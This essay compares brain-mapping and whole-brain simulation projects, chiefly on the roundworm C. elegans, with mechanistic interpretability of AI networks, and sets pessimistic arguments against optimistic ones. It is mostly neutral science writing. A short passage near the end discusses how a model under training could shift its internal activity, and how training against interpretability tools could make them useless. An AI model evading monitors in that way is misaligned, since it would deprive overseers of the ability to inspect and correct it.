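# What connectome and whole-brain simulation projects imply for the interpretability of neural networks

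## Brain maps, brain simulations and what an explanation would add

Whole-brain simulation is the attempt to reproduce the workings of a nervous system on a computer, usually starting from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. In mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, researchers try to explain what a trained artificial network does in terms of its internal parts and their interactions. People now cite the record of whole-brain simulation as evidence about the prospects of interpretability, and their usual example is the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Biologists had mapped the wiring of its 302 neurons by 1986, yet forty years later nobody can simulate it faithfully. People who make this comparison therefore doubt that researchers can explain a network with hundreds of billions of weights.

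Seol (2026) makes nearly the same argument in *The Giant Hippocampus*. Seol pairs the worm with a microprocessor of about 3,510 transistors, which standard neuroscience analyses also failed to explain. Seol then turns to GPT-3, a language model with roughly 175 billion parameters, or about 50 million for every transistor on the chip. If complete knowledge of the smaller system does not yield an interpretation, Seol writes, "adding that much complexity cannot rescue it".

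The claim about the worm is sound. In 2025, an essay in the magazine Asterisk described simulating the worm as still an open problem. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a 2024 simulation that joins the worm's brain, body and surroundings as a model of "a specific behavioral regime", not a digital twin of the whole nervous system. The implications for artificial networks are much less clear. Some people instead take the same failures as proof that brains are hard for reasons that artificial networks do not share.

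Four projects supply most of the evidence. A scattered group of academics launched OpenWorm in 2011 as an open-source effort to simulate the whole worm, from the channels in its cell membranes up to its behaviour. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes the Blue Brain Project as using supercomputers to build biologically detailed models of the cortex. The Human Brain Project set out in 2013 to reproduce a whole human brain on computers. The neuroscientist Henry Markram had won EU funding for it, which Asterisk puts at roughly 1 billion euros. The fruit fly models start from wiring diagrams such as FlyWire, a 2024 connectome of an adult fly's brain, and run them as networks of highly simplified neurons.

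### Making a map from dead tissue

A neuron is a cell that collects signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal through another fibre, the axon. Many neurons signal in all-or-nothing pulses called spikes, although biologists think only a few of the worm's neurons do. A synapse is the contact where one neuron's signal reaches the next. Every connection has a sign, which is whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, and a weight, which is how strongly it does so. A connectome usually lists how many synapses each pair of neurons shares. That count is a rough stand-in for the weight, but it doesn't show whether the connection excites or inhibits.

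Ordinary light microscopes cannot resolve these contacts reliably, so mapmakers use electrons, whose wavelength is far shorter. The animal has to be dead, since technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one under an electron microscope. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) compares the stack of images to the frames of a film. Every fibre must then be followed from one slice to the next. In current projects, software does most of this tracing and people correct its mistakes.

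According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the team that mapped the worm traced its neurons by hand, using coloured pens on printed micrographs, because their computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory and was not up to the task. The work took 15 years. The map included about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. It combined data from five animals: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. By the report's estimate, the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

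Even with cheaper slicing, electron microscopy captures very little of the brain's chemistry: which transmitter a neuron releases, which receptors are on the other side of the synapse, and which ion channels are in the membrane. These determine whether a synapse excites or inhibits, how strong it is, and how readily a cell responds. Microscopy also doesn't show a neuron's firing threshold or how that threshold shifts when the animal learns. Researchers can sometimes infer such properties from the structure, but Zanichelli and colleagues write that doing so in general "remains an unsolved challenge".

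### What an artificial network consists of

Artificial neural networks borrow their vocabulary from the brain but very little else. They consist of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies each incoming number by its connection's weight, adds the products, and applies a fixed function to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the unit's activation, the counterpart of a neuron's activity. In these networks, the sign of the weight shows whether a connection excites (positive) or inhibits (negative).

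The weights make up nearly all of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Engineers do not choose their values. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how a language model starts with random parameters and predicts the next word of a text. A separate algorithm then nudges every parameter in the direction that makes the right answer slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. Networks have grown from the 60,000 parameters of LeNet in 1998 to the 70 billion of Llama 3 in 2024, according to The Transmitter's *Not playing around*. Some now have trillions.

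Interpretability researchers look for features and circuits inside neural networks. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. It is often a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activations across many units that grows stronger as the property becomes more marked. A circuit is a set of connected parts, in a brain or an artificial network, that carry out an identifiable computation. The idea of a circuit came from neuroscience, and The Transmitter's *Trading places* calls the search for circuits in machine learning "a sort of connectomics in artificial systems". One much-studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands a drink to someone, the circuit identifies Mary as the recipient.

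Individual features rarely correspond to individual units. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a sceptical essay, notes that single neurons often respond to several unrelated features. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Three features can share two units if their directions lie 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The second unit's value then rises with one feature and falls with another, so it does not show on its own how strongly either is present. If only one feature is active at a time, however, the two units' values together identify it exactly.

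A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing this packing. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite activations as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. It turns a list of activations *x* into a longer list of feature strengths *f*, none of them negative, and then rebuilds *x* from *f* with a dictionary *D* that holds one direction per feature. In a common version, training minimises

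‖*x* − *Df*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on every active feature, and λ sets its strength. If the method works, each dictionary entry corresponds to something a person can name.

### Simulation and emulation

In ordinary speech and in much of neuroscience, a simulation is any computer model that behaves like the original. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, whether or not it works the same way inside. An emulation matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes at a chosen level of detail.

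Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain, so a model that matches the writer on familiar questions gives only weak evidence that it would match on unfamiliar ones.

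Even a perfect match in behavior can leave the mechanism undetermined. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares two small networks, one a simple chain and the other full of loops. In the chain, the input reaches the output along a single path, while in the looped network it passes through every other unit first. At the moment when the output appears, both networks follow the same input-output law, so an experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at that moment could not tell which network they were testing, however many trials they ran.

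Zanichelli and colleagues use "minimal brain emulation" for the least a model must include to count as an emulation. They treat faithfulness, or how closely the model's predictions match the living system, as a separate matter, so a model can have the right kind of parts and still predict badly. The phrase "at a chosen level of detail" also matters, because nobody yet knows whether simulating whole neurons is enough for a brain, or whether a model must include their compartments or the molecules inside them.

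### Map, running copy, explanation

People tend to call three different achievements "understanding a brain". The first is having a map of it. The second is having an emulation that one can run, give inputs and observe. The third is having an explanation of which parts do what and why the behaviour results, in terms a person can follow and use.

A circuit of three neurons is enough to show that a map of synapses doesn't determine activity. In this example, neuron A excites B and C through 10 synapses each, and B sends 10 synapses to C. Each synapse has a strength of 0.1, so each connection has a strength of 1, and a neuron's activity is the sum of its inputs. When A is held at 1, B settles at 1. C receives 1 from A and either 1 or −1 from B, so it settles at 2 if B excites it and at 0 if B inhibits it. A microscopist who counted every synapse correctly would draw the same connectome in both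 cases.

The drawing omits the strength of each connection as well as its sign. If B inhibits at half the assumed strength, C settles at 0.5, but the drawing looks the same. A running copy therefore requires a further measurement, and the direct way to get it is perturbation, which means deliberately changing B's activity and recording what happens to C. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* proposes doing this neuron by neuron, using light to control the cells, with the worm as the natural place to start. The LessWrong post *Explanatory power of C elegans neural models* asks how much to trust explanations of the worm's crawling based on modelled neural activity when the signs of the connections are unknown. The tentative answer there is "weak and highly uncertain".

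Suppose measurements confirm that B inhibits C at full strength, and suppose a signal takes one time step to cross each connection. If A turns on and stays on, C jumps to 1 at the next step, because only the direct signal has arrived, and falls back to 0 one step later, when the inhibition arrives through B. A running copy of the circuit reproduces this sequence and the correct sequence for any other input. The explanation is that C responds when A turns on but not while A stays on, because B brings a delayed signal that cancels the direct one. Someone who knows this can predict, without running the copy, that removing B will leave C active for as long as A is on. If this prediction failed, the explanation would be wrong.

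Interpretability researchers hold their own work to roughly this standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are model-level (about the network itself), ontic (referring to things that really exist inside it), causal-mechanistic (tracing causes step by step) and falsifiable. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise describes the goal as linking particular components and patterns of activation to specific capacities, such as translation or arithmetic, rather than merely observing inputs and outputs.

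Researchers studying an artificial network start with both a map and a simulation. The weights file is a complete map of the connections, including their signs and strengths. With the code that runs it, the file is also a running copy of the network, exact at every level that matters to the computation. Quanta Magazine compares full access to a model to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron, and adds that the numbers "don't add up to an explanation". Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the mathematics of what happens inside is fully known, but "we just don't know what it means". Researchers can also deliberately recreate the more limited access that neuroscientists have. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a language model receives another network's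 weights as text but cannot run that network, so it has only the map.

Jain and Lichtman would separate the second and third achievements less sharply. They propose to redefine understanding a neural circuit as being able to simulate its activity, predict what happens when someone silences a neuron or cuts a connection, and generate realistic new wiring diagrams. For brains this is a demanding standard, and perhaps the right one for now, given how far neuroscience is from meeting it. It transfers badly to language models, because anyone with a model's weights can reproduce its activity exactly and can test the effect of deleting a unit by running the model without it. By the first two of the three tests, the model would count as understood as soon as its training ended, which hardly anyone who works on such models believes.

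### The inference, step by step

People find size the most persuasive part of the argument. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) argues that with hundreds of billions of connections, any attempt at a precise explanation is "doomed to be too complex for any human to understand". AI Frontiers similarly doubts that anyone could compress terabytes of weights into a paragraph. The usual comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets the worm's neurons against the model's weights. Weights should be compared with connections, and Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* gives the worm about 7,000 of those. GPT-3 has some 25 million times as many weights as the worm has connections, which is still a huge ratio, though smaller than the 580 million obtained by counting neurons.

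Written out in full, the inference needs six premises.

1. Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm since 1986.
2. Nobody has turned that diagram into a faithful running copy of the worm, or into a full explanation of its behaviour.
3. The obstacle was the step from structure to function itself, and would have remained if researchers had also measured everything the diagram leaves out. The three-neuron circuit is a small counterexample, since there the only thing missing was a measurement.
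4. A trained artificial network resembles a nervous system in whatever made that step hard.
5. The step becomes harder as the number of parts grows, and no regularity in how large networks are organised makes up for it.
6. The understanding that people want of artificial networks is the kind that the worm projects failed to reach, an account of the whole system in terms of its parts. If a partial or coarser account would serve, failure at the complete one matters less.

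Conclusion: a mechanistic understanding of large artificial networks is out of reach, or at best very far off.

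## The case that the brain projects are a warning for interpretability

Neuroscientists were debating what a wiring diagram can explain well before anyone asked the same about language models. In April 2012 Sebastian Seung, then at MIT, and Anthony Movshon of New York University debated it at Columbia University. According to Hutton's recap, *Brain Brawl*, Seung argued that mapping every connection in a brain might let researchers see the physical traces of memories and the miswiring behind disorders such as schizophrenia and autism.

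Movshon had nothing against collecting data, but said, "I just don't think the connectome is the way to do it." He thought the big questions concerned patterns of wiring and activity that many brains share, whereas a connectome describes single cells in one individual. He also doubted that seeing all the connections would let anyone work out how they produce a perception or a memory. Some research suggested that molecular switches inside neurons help maintain memories, and a connectome would not show those switches. *Brainbrawl round-up* (2012), a viewer's account, adds that he compared the brain to a computer, whose hardware reveals nothing about its software.

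His main example was the worm. Biologists had run many elegant experiments with the help of its wiring diagram, he said in remarks quoted by Scientific American, but "that connectome by itself has not explained anything". Seung answered that the worm might be a special case, since its neurons are hard to record from. Carl Zimmer, one of the moderators, pointed out that this difficulty should not matter if Seung was right about wiring, since the function could then be worked out from the wiring alone.

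Because of the words "by itself", Movshon's claim could be about the map alone or about the map combined with experiments. When people say that nobody knows how the worm's brain works, Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University, who was in the audience, answers, "Yes, we do!" In the 1980s Martin Chalfie used the map to predict which interneurons, the cells between sensory and motor neurons, make the worm back away from a touch on the head and move forward from a touch on the tail. He confirmed the prediction by killing those cells with a laser. So Movshon's claim holds only for the map without experiments. Interpretability researchers can experiment on their networks as much as they like, so anyone who uses the brain projects to warn them has to show that a map combined with experiments also falls short.

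### One diagram, many possible circuits

Bargmann supplied much of the material for such a warning. In 2013 she and Eve Marder, who studies the nervous systems of crabs and lobsters, published a commentary in *Nature Methods* on what a connectome leaves out. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* calls it seminal. The commentary is more damaging than Movshon's speech because Bargmann relies on the worm's wiring diagram in her own experiments.

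By then biologists had found a function for more than 60 percent of the worm's neuron types, but they still did not know what most of the connections did and could not tell from the diagram which ones mattered. In the touch reflex, for example, the touch sensors in the tail, called PLM, make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neurons. Only one of those classes is essential to the reflex, and PLM connects to it through two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. In the head, the essential link accounts for only 2 of 58 synapses. Anyone who assumed that more synapses meant more influence would have picked the wrong connections, and most early guesses about the flow of information were wrong.

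Bargmann and Marder's explanation is that a single wiring diagram is compatible with many working circuits. Two neurons often influence each other by several routes at once, and the dominant route can change. Bargmann and Marder describe a simulation of five neurons in which the central neuron can follow either a fast or a slow rhythm, and changing the strength of any one of three sets of connections switches it from one to the other. This is a case of degeneracy, in which different internal settings produce the same behaviour. Chemicals that diffuse outside the synapses also alter how neurons respond, and an electron microscope does not show where they act. Even with fixed wiring, a pair of neurons changes its rhythm when an experimenter adjusts one current in one cell's membrane.

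Most of these facts are missing from a map of a brain but present in a file of weights. Bargmann and Marder end the commentary with a worry that applies to both brains and artificial neural networks, asking how anyone could model a large network without making the model as hard to understand as the original. They think the greatest challenge is finding methods that let people grasp the data, and that without such methods the field will build a machine that understands the brain better than people do.

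### What Hendrycks and Hiscott infer

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott's 2025 AI Frontiers essay has become the standard statement of pessimism about interpretability. They were responding to two events that spring. Google DeepMind researchers had announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for more interpretability work in the hope of an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

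Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly argue that a large AI model is a complex system, so an account of it built up from neurons and circuits is probably out of reach. Complex systems have huge numbers of parts joined by weak, nonlinear connections, and they show properties that a handful of the same parts would not. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists, for instance, do not track every molecule in the air. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study representations, which are patterns of activity across many neurons, using a method that Hendrycks helped to develop.

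They draw much less on the study of brains than people who cite them alongside the worm might expect, and they don't mention connectomes or brain simulations. They observe that a driver often cannot say why they chose one parking space over the next, and conclude that researchers are unlikely to get a step-by-step account of the reasoning of a similarly complex model. They also note that models often keep their overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, and compare this robustness to the brain's. The parking example is weak support because it shows that people are bad at explaining themselves, whereas interpretability researchers examine a system from outside with access to all its parts.

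Seol, the independent researcher who compared the worm with GPT-3 in July 2026, does make the connection to brain maps. Seol thinks that researchers lack a prior theory of which structures perform which computations, and that without one the usual interpretability tools only find correlations in a system that nobody designed to be interpretable.

These writers use three arguments that are easy to confuse: one from track record, one from complexity, and one from the fact that people already have exact copies of language models. Each depends on a different premise, so a finding that refutes one may not refute the others.

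### Track record

Skilled people have worked for decades on a nervous system of 302 neurons and have not reproduced it. The 2021 LessWrong post *Whole Brain Emulation* recounts the history. Three projects from the 1990s and 2000s stopped well short of their goals. By 2011 there were two new ones, OpenWorm and an effort by David Dalrymple at MIT. Dalrymple already knew that a connectome alone was not enough. He compared it to a circuit diagram with every component erased except the wires, and he planned to find out what the neurons did by perturbing them individually thousands of times and recording the results.

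Dalrymple put the chance of a complete functional simulation at 76 percent by June 2014 and 99.8 percent by January 2020. Both dates passed without one. He had left the project in 2012. In 2015, Stephen Larson, the coordinator of OpenWorm, said OpenWorm was only 20 to 30 percent of the way to where it needed to be.

The argument assumes that these failures show how hard the problem is, but the decades that passed don't measure how much work people did. Dalrymple later said that with $1 million in seed money he would not have had to cancel when he did, and according to the post, the recording technology was undeveloped and the funding absent. On that account, nobody has yet tried the decisive experiment, which is to measure everything the map omits and then build the emulation. The argument would collapse if a team did this and soon had a faithful emulation of the worm, but it would become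 much stronger if the team had all the measurements and still failed. For now, Dalrymple's forecast supports only a narrower lesson, that a person can know exactly which data are missing and still badly underestimate how long it will take to get them.

Interpretability's own track record bears on the question more directly than the worm's. Hendrycks and Hiscott review it method by method and call the returns so far "roughly nonexistent". In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on another dataset it responded to quite different ones. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders performed worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful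 intent in users' requests.

Some people in the field now partly accept this view. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which they could measure progress empirically. This is serious evidence against the methods people had tried by then, but weaker evidence that ambitious reverse-engineering is impossible. One method that kept giving correct explanations across new models and tasks would refute that stronger conclusion.

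### Complexity

An explanation as long as the thing it explains is useless. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* illustrates this with the work of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who described the nerve impulse with four variables, few enough for a person to run the model in their head. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that large AI models can be explained so compactly, since a one-paragraph explanation would have to be roughly a billion times shorter than the weights. They suggest that if such a summary existed, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model to begin with.

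Simple counting shows that most objects have no short description. There are 2ⁿ different strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ descriptions shorter than *n* − *k* bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than *k* bits. For *k* = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand. This count does not settle whether trained weights have a short description, because training shapes them to fit regularities in the data. A proof that they are incompressible is also unlikely. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that for any set of axioms there is a fixed length such that no proof from those axioms can establish that a particular string's shortest description is longer than that length.

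An experiment described in The Transmitter supports the pessimists. Keyon Vafa and colleagues used Newton's laws to generate tens of millions of artificial planetary orbits, then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict them. It predicted positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to infer the forces, its answers were nonsense, and the law of gravity they implied differed between subsets of the data. The network seems to have relied on many special cases instead of the one-line rule that generated the data. Even a network that performs a simple task well may therefore have no simple mechanism inside.

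Biologists have run into a similar problem. In The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026), Bence Ölveczky of Harvard recalls studying how the retina processes motion and how zebra finches sing. In both cases he could break the computation into simpler steps and explain each one in terms of the neurons and their connections. He then moved to the cortex, where complex behaviours have been hard to explain this way, and he now thinks neuroscience may need a new concept of understanding.

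*The limited upside of interpretability* takes the argument furthest. It claims that an advanced AI acting in the world will plausibly be computationally irreducible, meaning that no shortcut predicts what it will do faster than running it. But the post also allows that coarse-grained models have a realistic chance of making robust predictions in unfamiliar conditions. "No short description" could mean that nothing short reproduces every step, or that nothing short predicts what people care about. The first is quite likely true of a large model but does little harm to interpretability. Weather is similar, since forecasters can make useful predictions without reproducing every step of it.

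The argument therefore also needs the premise that a short description leaves out the behaviour that matters. Hendrycks and Hiscott defend this premise. They accept that researchers can compress models a good deal, but say that compression discards the rare cases, where the risks often are. To refute them, someone would have to write a short account of a large model and use it to correctly predict what the model does on rare and unfamiliar inputs.

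### Possession

Anyone who has a language model's weights can run a perfect copy of it, but still cannot explain how most of it works. Incomplete data cannot be the reason, although defenders of the brain projects can always argue that it is the reason those projects have not explained how the brain works.

Neuroscientists are now putting themselves in a similar position. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), Meta, Stanford, Neuralink and others have released or begun building large networks this year to predict the activity of human or mouse brains, and the field is divided over whether these models will explain anything. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, told The Brown Daily Herald (2026) that "now there's two things we don't understand instead of one thing". Amodei writes that the patterns AI finds in DNA and protein sequences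 are often hard for people to understand and give no biological insight.

These cases are less clear-cut than the language model's. A network that predicts brain activity is a simulation, and *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) warns that such a model can do well by exploiting spurious correlations instead of capturing the mechanism. If someone studied one and learned nothing about the brain, the cause might have been a bad model. That can't explain a failure to understand a language model, because researchers study its weights directly, not a simulation of them.

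This makes possession the strongest of the three arguments, but its support comes from language models, and it needs no evidence from the worm. If anything, language models are a warning to brain researchers, who could finish a perfect emulation and still have most of the explaining to do.

The argument depends on the premise that researchers' continuing failure to understand these systems reflects something lasting. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026) separates two claims in the common statement that AI is a black box: that nobody can look inside, which is false for anyone with the weights, and that nobody has finished understanding what is there, which is true but ordinary in a young field. The word "understand" is also ambiguous. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* argues that researchers can already find internal variables that track the outside world, and can sometimes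 steer behaviour by changing them. If understanding means an account as crisp as how turning a key starts an engine, the paper's answer is "surely not", for both language models and brains.

A good explanation of most of a large model would refute the argument from possession. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. But Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Cammarata and Hilton may be counting different things. Someone can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of neurons together produce an answer, and the argument from possession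 concerns how the answer is produced.

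## The case that artificial networks avoid the obstacles

The optimistic reply is that the brain projects failed for lack of data that anyone studying an artificial network has from the start. Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability and a co-founder of Anthropic, made this case in a short essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), which lists six advantages that interpretability researchers have over neuroscientists. Olah admits to knowing little about neuroscience, but *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of that year's Cosyne conference in Lisbon, describes Olah making much the same case there and accepts that it is technically right.

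### Recordings and weights

Neuroscientists can record from only some of an animal's neurons, have limited choice over which ones, and can present only a limited number of stimuli. Olah can record every unit in an artificial network while it processes millions of images. The recordings contain no noise, the units do not tire, and if the first recordings were the wrong ones, Olah can return to the same units, which will not have changed. Neuroscientists come closest to this by pooling their work. The International Brain Laboratory recruited groups around the world, had them put large numbers of mice through a tedious task, and publicly released the brain recordings and videos.

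Even with good recordings, researchers still have the problem of how to analyse them. At Cosyne, Alex Williams of New York University spent four hours teaching ways to compare two sets of neural signals, and said that no method is best in every case. Interpretability researchers have the same problem and use many of the same methods. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the linear probe, which researchers use to look for a weighted sum of activations that reveals some property of the input. This is essentially the technique that brain imagers call multi-voxel pattern analysis.

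The next advantage is that researchers have the weights, which a connectome leaves out. In the three-neuron circuit described earlier, they could look up whether B inhibits C. Olah thinks people can, with effort, read algorithms off the weights. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* gives an example from early work on image networks, in which a neuron that detects cars combines the activity of wheel detectors below the car with other visual signals.

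Image networks also contain fewer distinct neurons than their size suggests, because many units share the same weights. The network applies one curve detector at every position in the image. Olah puts the human primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process vision, at about 150 million neurons. The early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, have about 1,000 distinct ones, few enough for people to study each. This advantage is smaller for language models. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, about 300,000 in total.

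### Experiments and identical copies

A neuron that responds to pictures of dogs may detect the whole head, or only an ear, or something in the background that often appears with dogs. To find out, researchers can build a picture that excites the neuron as strongly as possible. They start with random noise *x*, calculate how the neuron's activation *a* would change with each pixel, and repeatedly take a small step, of size η, in the direction that raises it:

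*x* ← *x* + η ∂*a*/∂*x*

Whatever appears in the final picture is there because it made the neuron respond more. If a complete dog's head emerges, the neuron detects heads, and if only an eye emerges, it mainly detects eyes. However, researchers usually constrain the process to get recognisable pictures, and these constraints also affect what appears.

Nobody can calculate ∂*a*/∂*x* for a neuron in a living brain, because that would require the weights of all the connections leading to it. Neuroscientists instead train an artificial network to predict the neuron's responses, then optimise pictures for that network. Olah worries that a picture may excite the network because of something that doesn't affect the real neuron.

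Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, describes a case in which a stand-in was misleading. Language models trained only on text could predict activity in brain regions that process speech sounds. Longer written words tend to have more sounds, so the models could make good predictions from word length alone. When Toneva's group disrupted a model's information about word length, the model could no longer predict the activity.

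Toneva's group could run this test because researchers can change any part of an artificial network. The closest equivalent in neuroscience is optogenetics, which uses light to switch neurons on or off temporarily. Olah's examples include work by Bau and colleagues, who in 2018 removed trees and windows from a network's generated images by switching off particular neurons. In 2020, Hilton and colleagues blinded a game-playing agent to one enemy without damaging its other skills. In 2021, Cammarata and colleagues rewrote a large part of a network and inserted their version into the original. This is a more demanding test than switching neurons off, because the researchers had to understand that part well enough to build a replacement.

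*Representation biases* (2025) adds that researchers have complete control over how a model learns. They can train the same network again on different data, whereas a neuroscientist cannot raise the same mouse again in different conditions.

The last advantage Olah lists is that every laboratory can study the same network. If a neuroscientist reports an interesting neuron, others cannot examine it, since each brain has different neurons. The discoverer soon loses it too, when the probe comes out or the animal dies. Everyone who works on InceptionV1 can look up neuron 447 in layer 4c and find a car detector. Olah describes thousands of such neurons, which give other researchers places to start. Worm biologists have a weaker version of this advantage, since every worm has the same named neurons, such as the PLM touch sensors, but it has not been enough to give them a faithful simulation.

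In the comments on *The limited upside of interpretability*, the post's writer made the same comparison, asking whether anyone should expect to interpret very large networks when the Human Brain Project had failed with brains. A reader replied that the project had none of these advantages, and added three that Olah does not list: researchers can watch a network throughout its training, practise on small networks trained for toy tasks, and design networks to be easier to interpret. The project may also have attempted finer-grained predictions than interpretability researchers need.

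At Cosyne, Olah argued that if people cannot work out language models, they probably cannot work out the brain either. If artificial networks are the easier case, though, failing to explain brains is only weak evidence that people cannot explain artificial networks.

### A laboratory head's version

Amodei turned this optimism into a forecast in April 2025. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He urged neuroscientists to join the field because data are much easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains, but he based the forecast mainly on recent progress. Researchers who could not follow a model's reasoning a year earlier could now see a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activate a feature for Texas and then one for Austin.

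Amodei's aim is something like a medical scan, which helps a doctor diagnose a disease and check whether the treatment is working. He does not claim that anyone will soon have a complete account of a model. This is a more modest goal than the one the worm projects failed to reach, though a scan can still miss things. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, researchers had found at most about 3 percent of the concepts in Sonnet. Amodei also worried that AI was advancing too fast for interpretability to catch up.

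Leike was enthusiastic too, telling 80,000 Hours that "we have these perfect brain scanners — it would be insane not to use them." But he thought interpretability was very hard, because there is no particular reason for a model to use human concepts. Even with a perfect scan, researchers would still have to work out what to call the things they saw.

### Whether brains are surprisingly readable

Quintin Pope made a different argument for optimism in a 2021 post, *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*. Pope asks readers to imagine that aliens have handed over a collection of AIs, some as clever as a rat and some as clever as a person. Each one is different, and nobody can pause or copy them. Investigators can see inside only by opening the hardware and inserting up to ten electrodes, all much larger than the circuits. They have a few decades, but only 1960s technology.

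Electrical stimulation of some parts of a rat's brain acts as a reward and alters what the animal does, as James Olds and Peter Milner found in 1953. Robert Heath reported similar results in people ten years later. Anyone judging by the progress of interpretability would have expected researchers working under similar conditions to learn almost nothing. Since evolution did not select for readable brains, Pope concludes that capable and readable designs must be fairly easy to find, and that engineers who aim for them should do better than evolution did.

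The rat experiments support a weaker claim than this. Pope counts a system as interpretable if people can understand its algorithms or if they can usefully and predictably influence its behaviour by changing its internal states. Olds and Milner met only the second condition, because they found where to apply the current but not how the brain works out what is rewarding. Pope also concedes that publication bias and overselling probably make some results in brain research look better than they are.

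Forum writers have made the related argument that brains and neural networks are the only known routes to broad intelligence, and that a network is much easier to examine than a brain because its units compute in step and its weights are stored in a file. They are responding to critics who wish engineers had built AI from parts that are easier to read. On this view, most of the difficulty comes from the subject matter. A model that predicts writing about law, chemistry and gossip must hold a great deal of information about all three, and a hand-written program that did equally well would be just as intricate.

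Commenters raised two good objections. The first was that the structure of networks creates its own difficulties, such as superposition. The second was that if interpretability succeeded in turning a network into a readable program, then such a program must exist, and people might have written it directly. Programmers did write strong chess programs by hand before neural networks surpassed those programs.

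A program equivalent to a neural network can exist without anyone being able to find it, and even an exact translation can be too large to be useful. Consider a network of *n* units that each output their total input when it is positive and zero otherwise. For a given input, each unit is either on or off, and the set of units that are on determines a linear formula for the network's output. A decision tree that checks whether each unit is on can therefore reproduce the network exactly, but it may need as many as 2ⁿ endpoints, or about 10³⁰ for 100 units.

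### Where brains may be easier to read

An artificial network can be much easier to examine than a brain and still have a more confusing internal layout. Pope's argument raises this possibility, which Olah's list omits.

The brain's specialised regions stay in place. One commenter, who had studied the brain for years, gave the example of the substantia nigra, which has a specific job and sits in much the same place in different people and even different species. The commenter compared a neuron to a house in San Diego with an axon that reaches Manhattan and can move a few buildings along the street, but not to Washington. In an artificial network, by contrast, a function can sit anywhere or spread across several layers, and retraining the network may move it.

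This matters for monitoring models. The commenter doubted that a person with electrodes in their brain could learn to feel the same fear while hiding the activity in another region. A network under training has more freedom to move its activity around. Leike warns that training a model against interpretability tools would probably make the tools useless. Others in the thread replied that fixed wiring does not prevent flexible function, since artificial networks also have fixed connections and change only their strengths. Some also saw the cortex as highly adaptable, while the commenter thought it was much less so.

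Genes also give every member of a species much the same cell types and long-range wiring, and individual flies have very similar connections, so researchers can apply what they learn from one animal to another. Artificial networks have some of this regularity too. Olah has described separately trained image networks that developed the same detectors with the same connections. Some of these detectors resemble those in human vision.

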